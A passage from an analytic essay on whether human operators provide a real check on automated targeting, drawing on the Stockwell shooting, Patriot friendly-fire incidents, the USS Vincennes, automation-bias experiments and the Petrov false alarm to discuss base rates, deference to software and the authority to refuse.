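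Suppose that 20 people used the front door, that one of them was Osman, and that the police were four times as likely to report a "possible likeness" for him as for anyone else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they were following the right man was then about 17%. The man got off a bus and back on, but that would raise the chance only slightly, since anyone might do that at a closed station. Yet by the time the information reached the armed officers, the identification was in effect presented as certain.

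An inquest jury returned an open verdict in 2008 and found that one cause of de Menezes's death was that the surveillance officers' views about his identity had not reached the commanders and armed officers accurately. It also criticised the police for not obtaining better photographs of Osman and not stopping de Menezes before he reached public transport. They had about half an hour to stop him, far longer than anyone has with the man in the market.

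Everyone in the chain could have asked who had identified the man and how sure that person was, but each had reason to assume that a colleague with a better view had already settled it. The officers who fired controlled the weapons most directly but perhaps knew the least about who he was. An operator who sees only "target confirmed" on a screen would be in a similar position. The European court's ruling in the Armani Da Silva case suggests that the operator might have a good legal defence for the same reason.

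### Misread displays and wrong displays

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's system had classified the jet as a missile designed to attack radars, and it received no signal identifying the jet as friendly. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. A British military inquiry found that their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

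Ten days later another Patriot unit's display showed an incoming ballistic missile, but the unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the commander had ordered the launchers to be ready but had not ordered them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. She could have stopped the launch if she had realised what her order would do.

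In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a very small error rate was likely to cause a disaster. The operators had little experience of false alarms from which to learn this.

People can also misjudge a target when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and someone had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and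 he fired.

The display contributed to this error, because operators had to compare successive altitude figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Navy investigators put much of the blame on stress and on the crew's expectation of an attack. An autonomous system that relied on the recorded data might have held fire, so adding a human may not always make a weapon safer. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the machine was wrong and the soldiers needed to question it, but their training had prepared them to trust it.

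### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. All of them had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer that usually warned them of problems. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the problems it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, its users followed the advice in about two thirds of cases, although their instruments contradicted it.

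Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested decisions about killing in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published in *Scientific Reports*. Participants imagined controlling an armed drone. They saw eight pictures for less than a second each, marked with a symbol for an enemy or for a civilian. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot told them whether it agreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire.

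The robot's opinions were random, so participants would have done best to ignore it. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers in most cases, and the accuracy of their final answers fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance. They also became more confident when the robot agreed with them. One experiment found no difference between a robot in the room and one on a screen. In a second, a robot that looked and behaved more like a person was slightly more persuasive than the least humanlike one, but people often deferred to both.

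The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after drone strikes, and asked them to take the task seriously. But nobody could die, and the participants were not trained soldiers. They also got no feedback that would have shown them the robot was useless. People who are unsure of their memory may reasonably give some weight to a second opinion they assume is competent. The result is a poor estimate of how often a drone operator would defer to a machine's advice, but it is good evidence that people can follow worthless advice even when they believe lives are at stake.

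The study also casts doubt on a popular safeguard, requiring operators to form their own opinion before they see the software's. The participants did this, but most changed their answers after seeing the software's opinion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be. Participants could keep or change their answers.

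How people used the AI's advice depended on their knowledge of AI, their general trust in it and the difficulty of the task. Those who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could produce operators who trust the software too much. But the researchers measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the pattern.

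In these experiments, people deferred too much in some conditions, but the tasks differ too widely to give a single rate of deference. A more useful test for the market case would have trained operators watch real drone video, using software whose error rate they knew from experience.

### What makes a check useful

Larry Lewis (2018) examined American military operations for CNA, a research organisation that advises the US armed forces. In *Redefining Human Control*, he concluded that human control over the trigger is not enough on its own to prevent civilian deaths. In the operations he studied, people made the final decision and still killed civilians and friendly troops by mistake. He recommended human control across the whole process of finding, checking and attacking a target. The later strike in Kabul fits his argument, since people watched the car for eight hours and a person launched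 the missile.

An operator is most useful if she knows something the software doesn't. Suppose the software flags 100 harmless people as targets, and an operator with good independent information would recognise 90 of them as harmless. If she always acts on her own judgment, ten die. If she defers to the software in two thirds of the cases where she disagrees, 70 die. If she has only the same blurred picture as the software, she may not recognise many of the 90.

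A market guard who knows the tea seller by sight would be a much better check than a second analyst watching the drone's video. The operator's screen should also show why the software flagged the man, how old any intelligence about him is, and what nobody has confirmed. The words "possible likeness, not identified" might have prevented the shooting at Stockwell.

To make the operator less likely to defer to the software, designers could hide its classification from her and let the drone fire only if both independently identified the man as a bomber. She would still know that the software had flagged him, unless the system also showed her people it had not flagged. This safeguard would miss more bombers. If the operator and the software each identify 90% of bombers, and their errors are independent, the drone could fire on only 81% of them.

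No check of this kind can fully make up for a very low base rate. In the earlier example of a million shoppers, the detector flagged one bomber and about 1,000 harmless people. An operator who rejected 90% of the false alarms and never rejected a real bomber would still approve shooting about 100 harmless people along with the bomber. To make even half of her approvals correct, she would have to reject 999 of the 1,000 false alarms.

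A real bomber might detonate during the seconds a check takes, and the calculation of the value of waiting showed that this risk can outweigh the benefit of checking. But if an operator needs ten seconds to examine a picture of the man and the drone fires after three, she cannot check the target. She can only use her stop button to cancel shots at random or to cancel all of them.

It also matters what the drone does when its operator does nothing. If she is distracted or the radio link fails, a drone with a human in the loop holds fire, and a bomber may reach the stalls, whereas a drone with a human on the loop shoots a man whom nobody has looked at. Such moments will be more common if an army has one operator supervise ten drones. Earlier preparation can give her more time, for instance by putting guards at the entrances so that the first check happens a minute away from the crowd.

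**Authority to refuse.** An operator also needs to be able to reject the software's advice without proving it wrong. If her superiors question every refusal but never an approval, she will learn to approve. Some refusals will be mistaken, and her superiors should judge those by what she knew at the time, as they would a mistaken shot. The surveillance officers at Stockwell had doubts, but no procedure required the commanders to hear them before armed officers moved in.

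A human check can work when the operator has other evidence, time to think and superiors who will listen. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to assess the warning, and his role meant that his superiors would listen to him. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, ground radars had not confirmed the launch, and he did not fully trust the new system. His decision was partly a gamble, and the consequences of being wrong in either direction would have been enormous, but he had better information than the soldiers at the Patriot battery.

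Armies can measure how well their operators catch the software's mistakes. Airport security managers test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. In exercises, a drone unit could similarly show its operators videos of harmless people whom the software had wrongly flagged as targets and count how many they reject. The result would be only an estimate, because operators may behave differently when a shot is real. But if they approved strikes on 70 out of 100 of these people, their commander would have no good reason to call their approval a safeguard.
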